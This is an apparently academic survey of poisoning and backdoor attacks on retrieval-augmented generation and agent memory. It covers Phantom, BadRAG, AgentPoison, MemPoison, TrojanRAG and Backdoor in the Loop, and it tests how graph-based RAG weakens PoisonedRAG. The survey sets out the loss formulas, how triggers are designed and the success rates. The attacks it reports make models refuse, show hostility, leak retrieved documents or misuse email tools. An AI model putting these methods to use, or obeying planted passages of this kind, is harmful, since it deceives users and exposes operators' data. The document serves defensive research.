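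Passage A behaves as the attacker wants. Passage B has the lowest loss of the three but never reaches the generator. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, not on whether the passage reaches the 0.70 needed to enter the top five. In a real corpus, that threshold also varies between questions. A question that mentions Xbox brings up genuine passages about Xbox, so the planted one may need a higher score when the trigger is present.

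### Words that do not work as triggers

Some words barely change a question's embedding, so no planted passage can be retrieved only for questions that contain them. Chaudhari and colleagues state that a trigger works only if there is a vector v such that E_q(q) · v is above s(q) for every question with the trigger and below s(q) for every question without it, where s(q) is the score of the lowest-ranked passage in the top k. If s(q) were the same for all questions, the condition would be that a flat boundary separates the two groups in embedding space. The attacker must also find a text whose embedding is v.

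They ran the retrieval attack on 198 triggers taken from the vocabulary of MS-MARCO questions. For each trigger, they also compared 50 questions that contained the word with 50 that did not. A linear classifier could separate the two groups for almost every trigger, so that test did not help identify the effective ones. A hundred points are easy to separate in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The distance between the two groups' average embeddings predicted how well a trigger worked reasonably well, especially when the distance was very large or very small. This fits the formula above, since that distance is roughly the length of Δ.

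Chaudhari and colleagues called a trigger viable if the attack succeeded more than once. They chose this lenient cut-off because it split the triggers about evenly, so about half failed even this low standard. Phantom's main results come from a handful of well-known names, and an attacker using another brand could have much less success. Attackers can easily check whether a trigger is likely to work, because they need only the question encoder and a set of questions. An operator could run the same check to see which product names are most exposed.

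### What Phantom made the generators do

Chaudhari and colleagues tested five goals: refusal, a hostile opinion of the trigger, harmful output such as insults and threats, leaking the retrieved passages, and misusing an email tool. The main tests used Contriever and the MS-MARCO corpus, and retrieved the top five passages for each question. They tested each trigger on 25 real questions that contained it and averaged the results over three runs. For each goal, the table shows the published figures averaged over three triggers. The refusal triggers were iPhone, Netflix and Spotify, and the opinion triggers were Amazon, LeBron James and Xbox.

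| Generator | Refusal rate, no attack | Refusal rate, attack | Hostile opinion, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51% | 91% | 86% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | 55% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 83% | 90% |

The refusal figures overstate the attack's effect because some of these models often refused without it. With Spotify as the trigger, Gemma-7B's refusal rate rose from 57% to 67% of the questions.

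No model expressed the hostile opinion without the attack, so those figures reflect the attack's effect more directly. Retrieval was often the main limit. The Xbox passage missed the top five for 10.7% of the questions, so the attack could succeed on at most 89.3%, and it succeeded on 88% with Vicuna-7B. The plain command was enough for Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, while S_gen raised the success rate by about 38 points on each of the other two models. The harm varied among successful attacks. Some responses attacked the brand at length, but Llama-3-8B tended to open with a declaration of hatred and then answer the question helpfully, which would be more likely to confuse users than mislead them.

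Harmful output was harder to get. The command alone never produced it, and even after a much longer optimisation of S_gen, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of tests and Llama-3-8B made a death threat in 28%. The Vicuna models were the most vulnerable to leakage and repeated large parts of the retrieved text word for word. When Llama-3-8B had access to an email tool, it used it in 64% of tests although the user had not asked for an email.

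The attacker needs to know which retriever the system uses. A passage built for Contriever reached the top five 16% of the time on a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS-MARCO, and never on DPR or on ANCE, another retriever trained on labelled pairs. Even a passage built for DPR missed the top five for 29% to 62% of the questions, depending on the trigger. Knowing the corpus mattered far less. In one test, a passage optimised with MS-MARCO questions reached the top five every time in Natural Questions.

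Chaudhari and colleagues also used the plain command to test the refusal attack on two larger models whose internals they could not access. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of the questions, and GPT-4 refused 11% to 25%. They don't report how often these models refuse without the attack, so its real effect may be smaller.

Their last target was ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that runs RAG on the user's own computer. They did not know which retriever it used, so they built the passages using Contriever. With Xbox as the trigger and a small collection of texts about gaming, the planted passage ranked first and the model opened its answers with hostility towards Xbox. In a collection of about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the trigger "credit" led the model to print the emails it had retrieved. They gave no success rates for these demonstrations, and the results are surprising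 because passages transferred poorly between retrievers in the laboratory. ChatRTX's retriever may resemble Contriever, and the small gaming collection may also have contained few texts that could outrank the planted passage.

### A whole topic as the trigger

A single name appears in only some of the questions people ask about a topic. Someone asking about the US Republican Party might mention Donald Trump, red states or the pro-life movement. In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to cover all of these questions. Their attacker collects terms that appear often in news coverage or Wikipedia articles on the topic and uses each one as a trigger. The attacker can see the retriever's parameters but knows nothing about the generator.

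For a single trigger t, the planted passage p minimises the average over ordinary questions q of

−log [A / (A + Σ B_i)],

where A = exp(E_q(q ⊕ t) · E_p(p)) and B_i = exp(E_q(q_i) · E_p(p)). A measures how similar the passage is to a question with the trigger, and each B_i does the same for a question without it. Phantom's loss is a plain average, so many low scores can make up for one ordinary question that scores dangerously high. Here the exponentials let the highest-scoring ordinary questions dominate the sum, and the search concentrates on the questions most likely to set off the attack by mistake.

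It is difficult to build one passage that works for many triggers, because questions about Trump and questions about red states have different embeddings. A separate passage for each trigger works, but the attacker then has to plant a lot of them. Xue and colleagues start with one passage for each trigger, group the passages whose embeddings are similar, and then optimise a single new passage for each group. With ten of these merged passages planted, at least one appeared in the results for 98.2% of the questions with a trigger. When passages were instead optimised directly for the whole set of triggers, the figure was 29.6% with ten passages and about 72% with 200.

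The results depended heavily on the retriever. The table shows how often a planted passage reached the top ten for questions with a trigger. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| ANCE | 74.9% | 29.6% | 81.5% |
| DPR | 16.9% | 35.7% | 42.9% |

For questions without a trigger, the rate was below 0.6% in every case. DPR was trained on Natural Questions and ANCE on MS-MARCO, and each returned planted passages least often on its own training dataset. Two retrievers are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that operators might gain some protection by training the retriever on the kind of questions their users ask. Xue and colleagues report that ten planted passages made up 0.04% of the corpus, which implies a corpus of only about 25,000 passages, roughly a hundredth of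 the full Natural Questions corpus. In a larger corpus, the planted passages would have to outrank more genuine ones.

BadRAG's two ways of steering the generator rely less on direct instructions. To cause refusals, the planted passage claims that the retrieved context is private, so the model's safety training leads it to decline. GPT-4 refused 72% to 75% of the questions with a trigger, LLaMA-2 refused 83% to 87%, and Claude 3 Opus refused at least 98%. Without the attack, the models almost never refused. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's higher rate to stronger safety training. A passage that told the model to ignore the context produced refusals only 2.4% of the time.

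To steer opinion, the attacker plants real articles chosen because they are negative. With GPT-4, this raised the share of negative responses from 0.2% to 72% for questions about Trump and from 3% to 79% for TikTok, but the share reached only 30% for the topic "Chinese". Xue and colleagues suspect that models have seen so much material about race in training that a few articles influence them less. With passages written to be negative instead of real articles, only 4% of responses to questions about Trump were negative.

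A fact-checker would find nothing false in the articles selected for this variant, whereas PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG plant falsehoods. The bias comes entirely from the choice of articles given to the generator. The attack's weak point is the optimised text that gets the articles retrieved, which Xue and colleagues describe as meaningless.

### Designing the trigger instead of the passage

Phantom and BadRAG start from a given word and search for a passage to match, whereas Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, search for the trigger. They attack agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. Before acting, these agents look up similar past cases, each a request and the action taken, to use as examples. The attacker plants a few cases that pair an ordinary request plus the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. The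 attack takes effect when a later request contains the trigger.

The trigger t should move any request into a part of the embedding space that ordinary requests do not occupy. Two losses express this:

L_uni = −(1/(N·n)) · Σ_j Σ_m ‖E(q_j ⊕ t) − c_m‖,

L_cpt = (1/n) · Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ t) − Ē‖.

Here E is the encoder, which these agents use for both requests and stored cases. The vectors c_1 to c_N are the centres of N clusters of ordinary cases, and Ē is the average embedding of the n requests with the trigger added. Minimising the first loss moves the embeddings of those requests away from the ordinary clusters, and minimising the second moves them close together. The planted cases also contain the trigger, so their embeddings end up in the same region. A handful of planted cases is enough because there are almost no ordinary cases nearby to be retrieved instead. The search also favours triggers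 that read naturally within the request and make the harmful action more likely.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested a driving agent with 20 planted cases among about 23,000, a question-answering agent with 4 planted passages among 10,000, and an agent that manages health records with 2 planted cases among 700. On average, all the retrieved cases were planted in 81.2% of tests, and the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. The abstract's claim of more than 80% success therefore matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of final effects. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

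Even the 62.6% may overstate the attack's effect. On the question-answering agent with LLaMA-3 and one type of retriever, a rival attack called BadChain had a final success rate of 45.1%, although it filled the results with planted cases in only 1.2% of tests and never produced the intended action after doing so. The agent answered only 51% of questions correctly with no attack, so ordinary mistakes probably count as successes here. AgentPoison's 72.5% in the same setting is still well above BadChain's rate, but much of it may have nothing to do with the attack.

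AgentPoison's triggers transferred to other retrievers much better than Phantom's passages did, including to an OpenAI embedding model that the attacker could use only through an API. One likely reason is that in AgentPoison the request and the planted case share unusual text, so a different encoder will often still place them near each other. Phantom's passage has to match a direction specific to one encoder.

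### Triggers people type and triggers they must be given

With Phantom and BadRAG, users type the trigger on their own, so the attacker only has to wait. But the attacker cannot change the word, which may be one of the many that do not work, and genuine documents about the brand will compete for the top k. A popular trigger also exposes the attack to many users, any of whom might report an answer that declares hatred for Amazon.

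AgentPoison, by contrast, can use whatever trigger works best in the embedding space. Users are unlikely to set it off by accident, so the attacker has to get it into the request. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The attacker can hide the trigger in a web page, email or shared document that the user asks an agent to summarise. A phishing message can persuade the user to include it, especially if the attacker has adapted the trigger to phrases the user often uses. An attacker with access to the same agent can also type it directly.

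An attacker who uses the first of these routes, placing text in a document that the agent will read, could put a malicious instruction there and skip the planted case. The backdoor's advantage is that the later document needs only a few harmless-looking words, because the harmful content is already in the knowledge base. This helps the attacker if the operator screens incoming documents more strictly than stored ones, but if the operator screens both equally, the attacker just has two texts to hide instead of one.

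### Later tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues also partially replicated AgentPoison. They built personal, medical and financial agents and gave each one 2,000 harmless memory entries and one poisoned entry. When the system stored text word for word, as ordinary RAG does, AgentPoison's entry ranked first for 83%, 59% and 43% of requests with the trigger. The average, 62%, matches the retrieval rate that Chen, Xiang and colleagues reported for a single planted case, although the agents and exact measures differ.

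In many newer agents, a language model extracts what seems worth remembering and rewrites it before storing it, instead of saving the text word for word. The table compares AgentPoison with Wang and colleagues' own attack, MemPoison, on agents that store text word for word and on agents that use A-Mem, LangMem or Mem0, which are memory systems that extract and rewrite. An attack succeeds if the agent's final response follows the planted content. The three figures are for the personal, medical and financial agents.

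| Storage | AgentPoison | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 72%, 51%, 43% | 99%, 94%, 92% |
| A-Mem | 31%, 8%, 6% | 89%, 90%, 90% |
| LangMem | 2%, 0%, 0% | 83%, 77%, 79% |
| Mem0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 95%, 94%, 91% |

AgentPoison fails in the memory systems because its trigger has no connection to the rest of the entry, so the extraction step may drop the trigger as noise, store it separately from the harmful content or reword it. MemPoison is designed to avoid this. Its trigger looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, since language models tend to copy names exactly, and a single sentence that makes sense only as a whole joins the trigger to the harmful content. Without that joining sentence, the attack on Mem0 never succeeded. Three-token triggers worked best because the extraction step paraphrased longer ones more often. Rewriting text before storage therefore stopped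 AgentPoison, which was not designed to survive it, but gave little protection against MemPoison, which was.

Newer generators reduced MemPoison's success rate only modestly, from 95% with GPT-4o-mini to 85% with GPT-5.4, 88% with Claude Opus 4.6 and between 82% and 89% with four other recent models. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also examines attacks on agents' memory, and identifies four channels through which an attacker can write to it and six classes of attack.

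MemPoison is still an attack with an inserted trigger, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun Phantom or BadRAG. The figures for triggers that people type naturally date from 2024 and come from generators no newer than GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with retrievers such as Contriever and DPR. MemPoison's results give some reason to expect that a current generator would follow a planted passage once it was retrieved. They are much weaker evidence about whether a current retriever would return a passage built around a brand name, and the 2024 results varied most at the retrieval step.

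## Triggers trained into the retriever or the generator

Phantom's attacker has to work with whatever retriever the victim uses, and about half of the words that Chaudhari and colleagues tried failed as triggers. An attacker who trains the retriever can choose the trigger word first and then train the model to respond to it. In this supply-chain attack, the attacker publishes a backdoored model, which the victim downloads and uses to search its own documents. Training a good retriever is expensive, so many developers take one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Alternatively, the attacker can poison only the training data and let the victim train the model.

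### How a retriever learns a second rule

Dense retrievers such as DPR learn from pairs, each made up of a question and a passage that answers it. Contrastive training raises the score of the correct passage relative to wrong ones. For a question q with the correct passage p⁺, the loss is

L = −log [exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(q, p_j)/τ)].

Here s is the inner product of the two embeddings, and the sum runs over p⁺ and a set of wrong passages. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate the sum. In effect, a training step moves the question's embedding in the direction

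E_p(p⁺) − Σ_j w_j · E_p(p_j),

where w_j is passage j's share of the sum. The question moves towards its correct passage and away from the wrong passages that currently score highest.

The loss rewards any feature that helps identify the correct passage. Normally that feature is the subject, so the encoders learn to match subjects. If the question and passage in some training pairs also share an unusual feature, the encoders can learn to match that too.

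Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammatical errors as the shared feature. They added typical learners' mistakes, such as a wrong article or verb form, to both the question and the passage in 20% of the training pairs. Each question kept its correct passage, so someone checking the pairs would find no wrong answers. They then added similar mistakes to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the corpus (0.048%) to stand in for the attacker's content.

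Suppose a passage's score is the sum of a subject match and an error match. For an ungrammatical question, the genuine passage might score 0.8 for its subject and nothing for errors, while a planted passage on an unrelated subject scores 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and wins. If the user writes the same question correctly, the error match disappears and the planted passage is left with 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

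In the experiments, at least one planted passage reached DPR's top five for 18.9% of the ungrammatical questions from Natural Questions and 52.2% of those from SQuAD. For correctly written questions, the rates were 0.5% and 1.5%. Accuracy at finding the right passage for correctly written questions changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point on each of the five datasets. These figures measure only retrieval, not whether a generator would use an irrelevant passage.

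The victim's training choices also affect how well the backdoor works. Developers often train retrievers on hard negatives, which are wrong passages that closely resemble the question, because this improves accuracy. On the WebQuestions dataset, a retriever trained only on hard negatives returned a planted passage in the top five for 59.9% of ungrammatical questions, compared with 3.5% for a retriever whose wrong passages all came from other pairs in the same training batch. Some of those other pairs are poisoned too, so training pushes some ungrammatical questions and passages apart while pulling others together. This happens less with hard negatives because they are mostly clean. But the retriever trained only on hard negatives also returned planted passages for 14.5% of correctly written questions, which makes the backdoor easier to notice.

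### TrojanRAG's joint training

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, assume that the attacker trains the whole retriever and supplies it together with a poisoned corpus. The attacker picks one wrong answer for each type of question. Every "who" question with the trigger should get the answer "Jordan", for example, and every "where" question should get "China". For each of 1,200 questions from Natural Questions, a language model wrote five passages that support the chosen answer. Training then minimises

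R_c(θ) + Σ_i R_i(θ),

where θ stands for the retriever's parameters. R_c is the contrastive loss on ordinary questions and their genuine passages, and R_i is the same loss on questions with trigger i and their planted passages. Training on both together teaches the new rule without losing the old one.

TrojanRAG also uses a knowledge graph, but to improve retrieval. A language model condenses each question, answer and set of passages into a triple, such as "China, will hold, the next Olympic Games". The attacker adds the triple as metadata, which gives the retriever a short, precise text to match. The victim's system still retrieves from a collection of texts, so the attack does not target a graph.

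Some triggers were rare letter combinations that the attacker would have to type, while others were ordinary openings such as "Can you tell me", which users may well type themselves. With Vicuna as the generator, the attacker's answer appeared in 90% of responses to Natural Questions with the rare triggers and 89% with the ordinary ones. On HotpotQA, the rates were 75% and 61%.

Backdooring the retriever had a mixed effect on accuracy for questions without a trigger. Vicuna's accuracy on Natural Questions was 42.0% with a clean retriever and 39.3% and 43.8% with the two backdoored versions. Gemma's fell from 50.5% to 44.3% with the ordinary-trigger version, a drop that a careful operator might notice. Under attack, ChatGLM, another of the generators, gave the attacker's answer to 83.5% of the target questions in Natural Questions, but the backdoor can't account for all of that because the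 figure was already 57% with a clean retriever.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies retriever backdoors to coding assistants. The attacker looks for triggers that are rare in clean code but common in vulnerable code, so they look natural in the code the retriever promotes.

### A backdoored retriever with a clean corpus

Long and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues still need planted documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, leave the corpus alone and change only the retriever. Their target is an agent that searches repeatedly, reading the results of each search before it decides whether to search again or answer. In round t, the agent writes a new query q_t, and the retriever receives

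x_t = Q ⊕ q_t,

which is the user's original question Q followed by the new query. If Q contains the trigger, the retriever sees it in every round, however the agent words its own queries.

The main attack hides useful evidence. For each training question with the trigger, the attacker picks a passage b_t that the original retriever ranked near the bottom and trains the new retriever as if b_t were the correct result. The full loss is

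L = L_clean + λ · L_attack,

where L_clean is the ordinary contrastive loss, L_attack is a contrastive loss with b_t in place of p⁺, added up over the rounds, and λ sets the strength of the attack. The training set had 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones.

Xu, Hua and Xiao built backdoored versions of two dense retrievers, Contriever and E5, for each of three triggers: "author", "how" and a pair of hash signs. They tested a search agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and is 100 for a perfect match. The table shows F1 for the trigger "author". The last two columns come from a separate test on unmodified questions that already contained the word.

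| Dataset and retriever | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger inserted | Original, "author" already present | Backdoored, "author" already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 21.7 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 | 55.8 | 24.9 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 | 81.1 | 67.2 |

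Across all three triggers, the backdoor changed F1 on clean questions by at most 1.92 points, and that largest change was an improvement. Inserting the trigger into the questions cut F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. But this drop was measured on the same backdoored retriever, with and without the trigger in each question. Xu, Hua and Xiao did not report how the original retriever handles questions with a stray "author" or "how", so the insertion itself may have caused some of the drop.

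The test on unmodified questions avoids this problem because both retrievers received the same text. On 90 questions that already contained "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever. A sample of 90 gives only a rough estimate, but the drops of more than 30 points on HotpotQA are far too large to be chance. This result is also the more worrying one in practice, because people can set off the backdoor by asking an ordinary question about who wrote a book.

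### Why ordinary quality tests miss it

"Author" appears as a separate word in 0.8% of the questions in TriviaQA and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. If a trigger appears in a fraction f of the test questions and lowers their F1 by d points, the average F1 falls by f · d. For E5 on TriviaQA, that is 0.008 × 15.8, or about 0.13 points. A loss of 30 points on 3% of the questions would lower the average by 0.9 points, less than some of the changes that the backdoor training caused on clean questions.

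An operator who downloads a backdoored retriever may also have no clean version to compare it with. Breaking the scores down by the words in each question could reveal the backdoor, but the operator does not know which word to look for, and a test of 1,000 TriviaQA questions would contain about eight with "author". Such a rare trigger also affects few users. A backdoor on "how" would affect many more but would show up in most tests.

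### More searches, worse answers

Searching again may not help an agent recover from bad results if its retriever is backdoored and receives the original question every time. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, was less effective against an agent that wrote its own queries.

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested this with a second attack, which trains the retriever to return one existing document, a Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, whenever the question contains "author". The article appeared in the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of the triggered questions. With E5 on HotpotQA, the average number of searches rose from 2.2 to 3.0, and F1 fell from 57.0 to 28.1. In one example, the agent answered a question about the US president's helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the cathedral article.

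So further searching did not restore the agent's accuracy. It is unclear whether it helped at all, because the agent was not compared with one limited to a single search. The result also depends on what the agent sends to the retriever. If it sent only its own queries, rewording might remove the trigger, though an agent looking for the author of a book would probably keep the word. The agent still answered many triggered TriviaQA questions correctly, perhaps because it knew the answers from training. Its accuracy fell more on HotpotQA, where it has to combine evidence from several documents.

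A third attack is meant to waste the victim's resources by prolonging an agent's searches. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained a separate model on records of past searches to estimate which passages tend to make the agent stop searching, then trained the retriever to favour passages that don't have this effect. The strongest version raised the average number of searches from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. The text in the agent's context grew by 81% to 87%, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. Some of the extra searching may be a response to useless evidence, since the cathedral attack also prolonged searches without being designed to.

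They present this as a way to exhaust the agent's budget, but the wrong answers are the more serious harm. At most 6 triggered questions in 1,000 exceeded the context-length limit. With a trigger as rare as "author" in TriviaQA, nearly doubling the text for each affected question would add less than 1% to the operator's total.

### Removing the backdoor

Deleting documents cannot remove this backdoor, because the attacker didn't plant any. Xu, Hua and Xiao tried to remove it by training the backdoored E5 retriever further on clean examples, for up to 30 passes through the data. On HotpotQA, the best version still had a triggered F1 of 25.5, compared with 25.6 before. Removing 30% of the weights in most layers before this training did not help either. They also found that an attacker can make the backdoor harder to detect while keeping most of its effect. Switching to a trusted retriever would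 remove the backdoor, but the operator would have to re-embed the whole corpus.

### Leaking documents through the generator

Attackers can use the same supply-chain route to steal retrieved documents. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, poisoned 5% of the data used to fine-tune a small Gemma model. The model then reproduced retrieved documents in 94.1% of tests with the trigger. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGLeak*, trained generators to disguise the leaked text so that filters would miss it. They report success rates of 58% to 100%, but on source code the clean models already scored 40% to 44% by the same measure.

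### What access the attacker needs

| Attack | Control over training | Documents planted | Who types the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | None | 1 | Ordinary users |
| Long and colleagues | 20% of the retriever's training pairs | 10,000 | Ordinary users |
| TrojanRAG | The whole retriever | 6,000 for Natural Questions | Attacker or ordinary users |
| Backdoor in the Loop | The whole retriever | None | Ordinary users, if the trigger is a common word |
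| Peng and colleagues | 5% of the generator's fine-tuning data | None | Attacker |
| RAGLeak | The whole generator | None | Attacker |

Neither kind of access is clearly easier to get. Phantom's attacker needs to plant only one document, but has to know which retriever the victim uses. An attacker who supplies the retriever avoids that problem and can reach every operator who downloads it. However, this attacker has to persuade operators to choose that model over better-known ones, and cannot easily target a particular company.

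The supply-chain route matters most for corpora that outsiders cannot edit, such as a curated collection of scientific papers. The attacker in *Backdoor in the Loop* still needs some knowledge of the documents to build the training examples, which is easy to get for Wikipedia but much harder for a company's private files. An attacker who leaves the corpus untouched can also only change which existing passages are retrieved. A backdoored retriever can hide the genuine episode list for *Chicago Fire*, but it cannot supply a passage that gives the total as 24 unless the corpus already contains one.

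## How a graph index is built, and why ordinary poison weakens in it

PoisonedRAG, DenialRAG and Phantom rely on the generator receiving the planted passage more or less as the attacker wrote it. Graph-based RAG adds a step that can change or lose the attacker's wording. Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks every document into facts, and software joins these into a knowledge graph. The graph helps answer multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts, and questions about a whole corpus, such as what its main themes are.

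*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known system of this kind, Microsoft's GraphRAG. Many researchers also use the name loosely for the whole family of systems.

### From passages to communities

GraphRAG first splits the documents into passages. A language model then lists the entities in each passage and the relations between them, with a short description of each. Edge and colleagues give the example of a news item about NeoChip, an invented chipmaker that Quantum Systems bought in 2016. The model extracts the two companies as entities and one relation between them, which can be written as the triple "Quantum Systems, owned, NeoChip". The graph therefore stores the model's paraphrase of the passage and omits anything the model does not extract.

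The next step merges repeated mentions. In the published version, two mentions become one node only if their names match exactly, so "NeoChip" and "NC" could become separate nodes. A language model condenses the descriptions collected for each node into one description. Repeated relations merge into a single edge, and the number of repeats becomes the edge's weight. If five passages state that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip, the graph has one edge with a weight of 5.

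The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes, and keeps dividing them until they cannot be split further. A language model writes a community summary for each one. If a community has too many facts to fit in the prompt, the software starts with the most prominent edges. An edge's prominence is the sum of its two nodes' degrees, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. Summaries of large communities can draw on those of the smaller communities inside them.

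### How GraphRAG answers a question

GraphRAG uses global search for questions about the whole corpus. The language model drafts partial answers from batches of community summaries and scores each draft from 0 to 100 for helpfulness. The software discards drafts that score 0 and adds the others to a final prompt, most helpful first, until the prompt is full.

Local search handles questions about particular things, such as the healing properties of chamomile, an example from Microsoft's *Local Search* documentation. The retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the entity descriptions and picks the closest entities. According to Bertelsmann's *How Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step (Part 2/2)*, an engineer's account of the code, the software then collects every relation, community and source passage that includes one of these entities. It ranks each type separately, because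 the results rarely all fit in the prompt.

So the generator can still see some of the original text. A planted passage that mentions a retrieved entity may reach the prompt word for word, even if its false claim never became an edge in the graph.

### LightRAG and curated graphs

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster alternative that also uses a language model to extract entities and relations from passages, but does not group them into communities. The system gives every entity and relation a short search key and a paragraph of text for the generator to read. When a question arrives, a language model picks out specific keywords, which the system matches to entities, and broad ones, which it matches to relations. The system then adds the immediate neighbours of these matches. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) lists source passages among the things LightRAG returns,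 so the planted text may survive intact here too.

The two systems also differ in how they take in new documents. LightRAG extracts a graph from the new document alone and adds its nodes and edges to the existing graph. According to *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GraphRAG has to rebuild its whole index when the corpus changes. A planted document can therefore start to influence LightRAG at the next update, but it can't influence GraphRAG until the operator rebuilds the index.

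A third type of system retrieves triples from an existing knowledge graph, such as a medical database, without extracting anything from text. *RAG Safety* (2025) examines attacks on these systems and notes that even graphs an organisation curates internally can contain errors if software helped to build them. An attacker has to get a false triple into the graph, which may be difficult, but no language model then rewrites it or weighs it against other documents. The evidence that extraction weakens poison therefore does not apply to these systems.

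### PoisonedRAG against a graph

Liang and colleagues tested whether PoisonedRAG, whose planted passages consist of the target question followed by a false claim, still works on graph-based RAG. They used about 300 multi-hop questions in each of four datasets. The first three covered geography (from Wikipedia), medicine (from the Hetionet knowledge graph) and cyber-security (from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques), respectively. The fourth drew on MuSiQue. For each question they planted five texts of at most 30 tokens. Both graph systems used GPT-4o-mini as the language model, and the study focused mainly on local search.

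The experiments used only the black-box version of PoisonedRAG because extraction often paraphrases or cuts the optimised opening of a white-box passage, and because GraphRAG compares the question with entity descriptions instead of passages. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Dataset | Plain RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
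| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The attack lost about 30 points on MuSiQue and cyber-security but only 10 to 13 on the other two datasets. The graph systems still answered 57% to 68% of the target questions wrongly.

Any wrong answer counts as a success here, so the rates include mistakes that the systems would have made without poison. Liang and colleagues do not report how many there were, and their 100% clean accuracy can't be used to estimate the number, because it measures whether answers to other questions stayed the same after the attack. For geography, PoisonedRAG's success rate on GraphRAG fell from 59.3% to 34.7% when a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote the planted texts. Unless planted text corrects mistakes, GraphRAG's ordinary error rate was at most 34.7%, and the poison accounts for at least 24.6 points of the 59.3%.

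Mistakes that the systems make without poison could also distort the comparison between them. Liang and colleagues based their questions on random paths through the graph that GraphRAG had built from the clean documents, so GraphRAG's index contained the facts needed to answer them. Plain RAG retrieved only three passages and could easily miss one of the two facts a question required. If so, it would have made more mistakes without poison, and the table would exaggerate how much protection the graph provides. LightRAG's corresponding retrieval setting was 60, which lets it retrieve much more genuine material. Retrieving more genuine material also weakens PoisonedRAG on plain RAG, so part of LightRAG's advantage may not come from its graph.

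They also report the same four GraphRAG rates for a targeted test, in which only the attacker's chosen answer counts as a success. Either every wrong answer happened to match the attacker's choice, or they reported the same measurements under two definitions of success.

### A second measurement

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the worst of these problems in a separate study, *KEPo*. They had GPT-4o judge whether each response supported the attacker's chosen answer. They also calculated the success rate on just the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives PoisonedRAG's average over MuSiQue and two datasets from GraphRAG-Bench, one built on stories and the other on medical texts. HippoRAG 2, a third graph-based system, uses both whole passages and shorter phrases as nodes.

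| System | All questions | Questions answered correctly before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 42.6% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 31.5% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 22.9% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 8.3% |

Removing the questions that a system already got wrong widens the gap in the attack's success rate between plain RAG and GraphRAG's local search from 40 points to 47, so ordinary mistakes by plain RAG do not explain the gap. Its size depends heavily on the documents. GraphRAG's local search cut the attack's success rate from 84.2% to 53.6% on MuSiQue, but from 72.2% to 15.2% on the medical texts.

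Both teams were introducing new attacks designed for graphs, so neither had much reason to adapt PoisonedRAG. Their figures measure how well an attack built for plain RAG works on a graph when reused unchanged, which is a fairly weak test of the graph's resistance to poisoning.

### What extraction and merging do to planted text

One proposed cause is that extraction drops or rewrites the planted text. Chen and colleagues point out that the copied question at the top of a PoisonedRAG passage states no fact, so the extracting model has little to take from it. The model may also overlook the false claim below the question and leave it out of the graph.

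Liang and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this from GRAGPoison, their own attack on graph-based RAG. It plants several texts about the same false relation, and its average success rate was 4.2 points lower when these texts were placed together in the corpus than when they were spread out. They reason that a passage holding several of the texts gives the model only one chance to extract them all. That loss is small next to PoisonedRAG's drop, and they don't report how many PoisonedRAG claims made it into the graph, which would be the obvious test.

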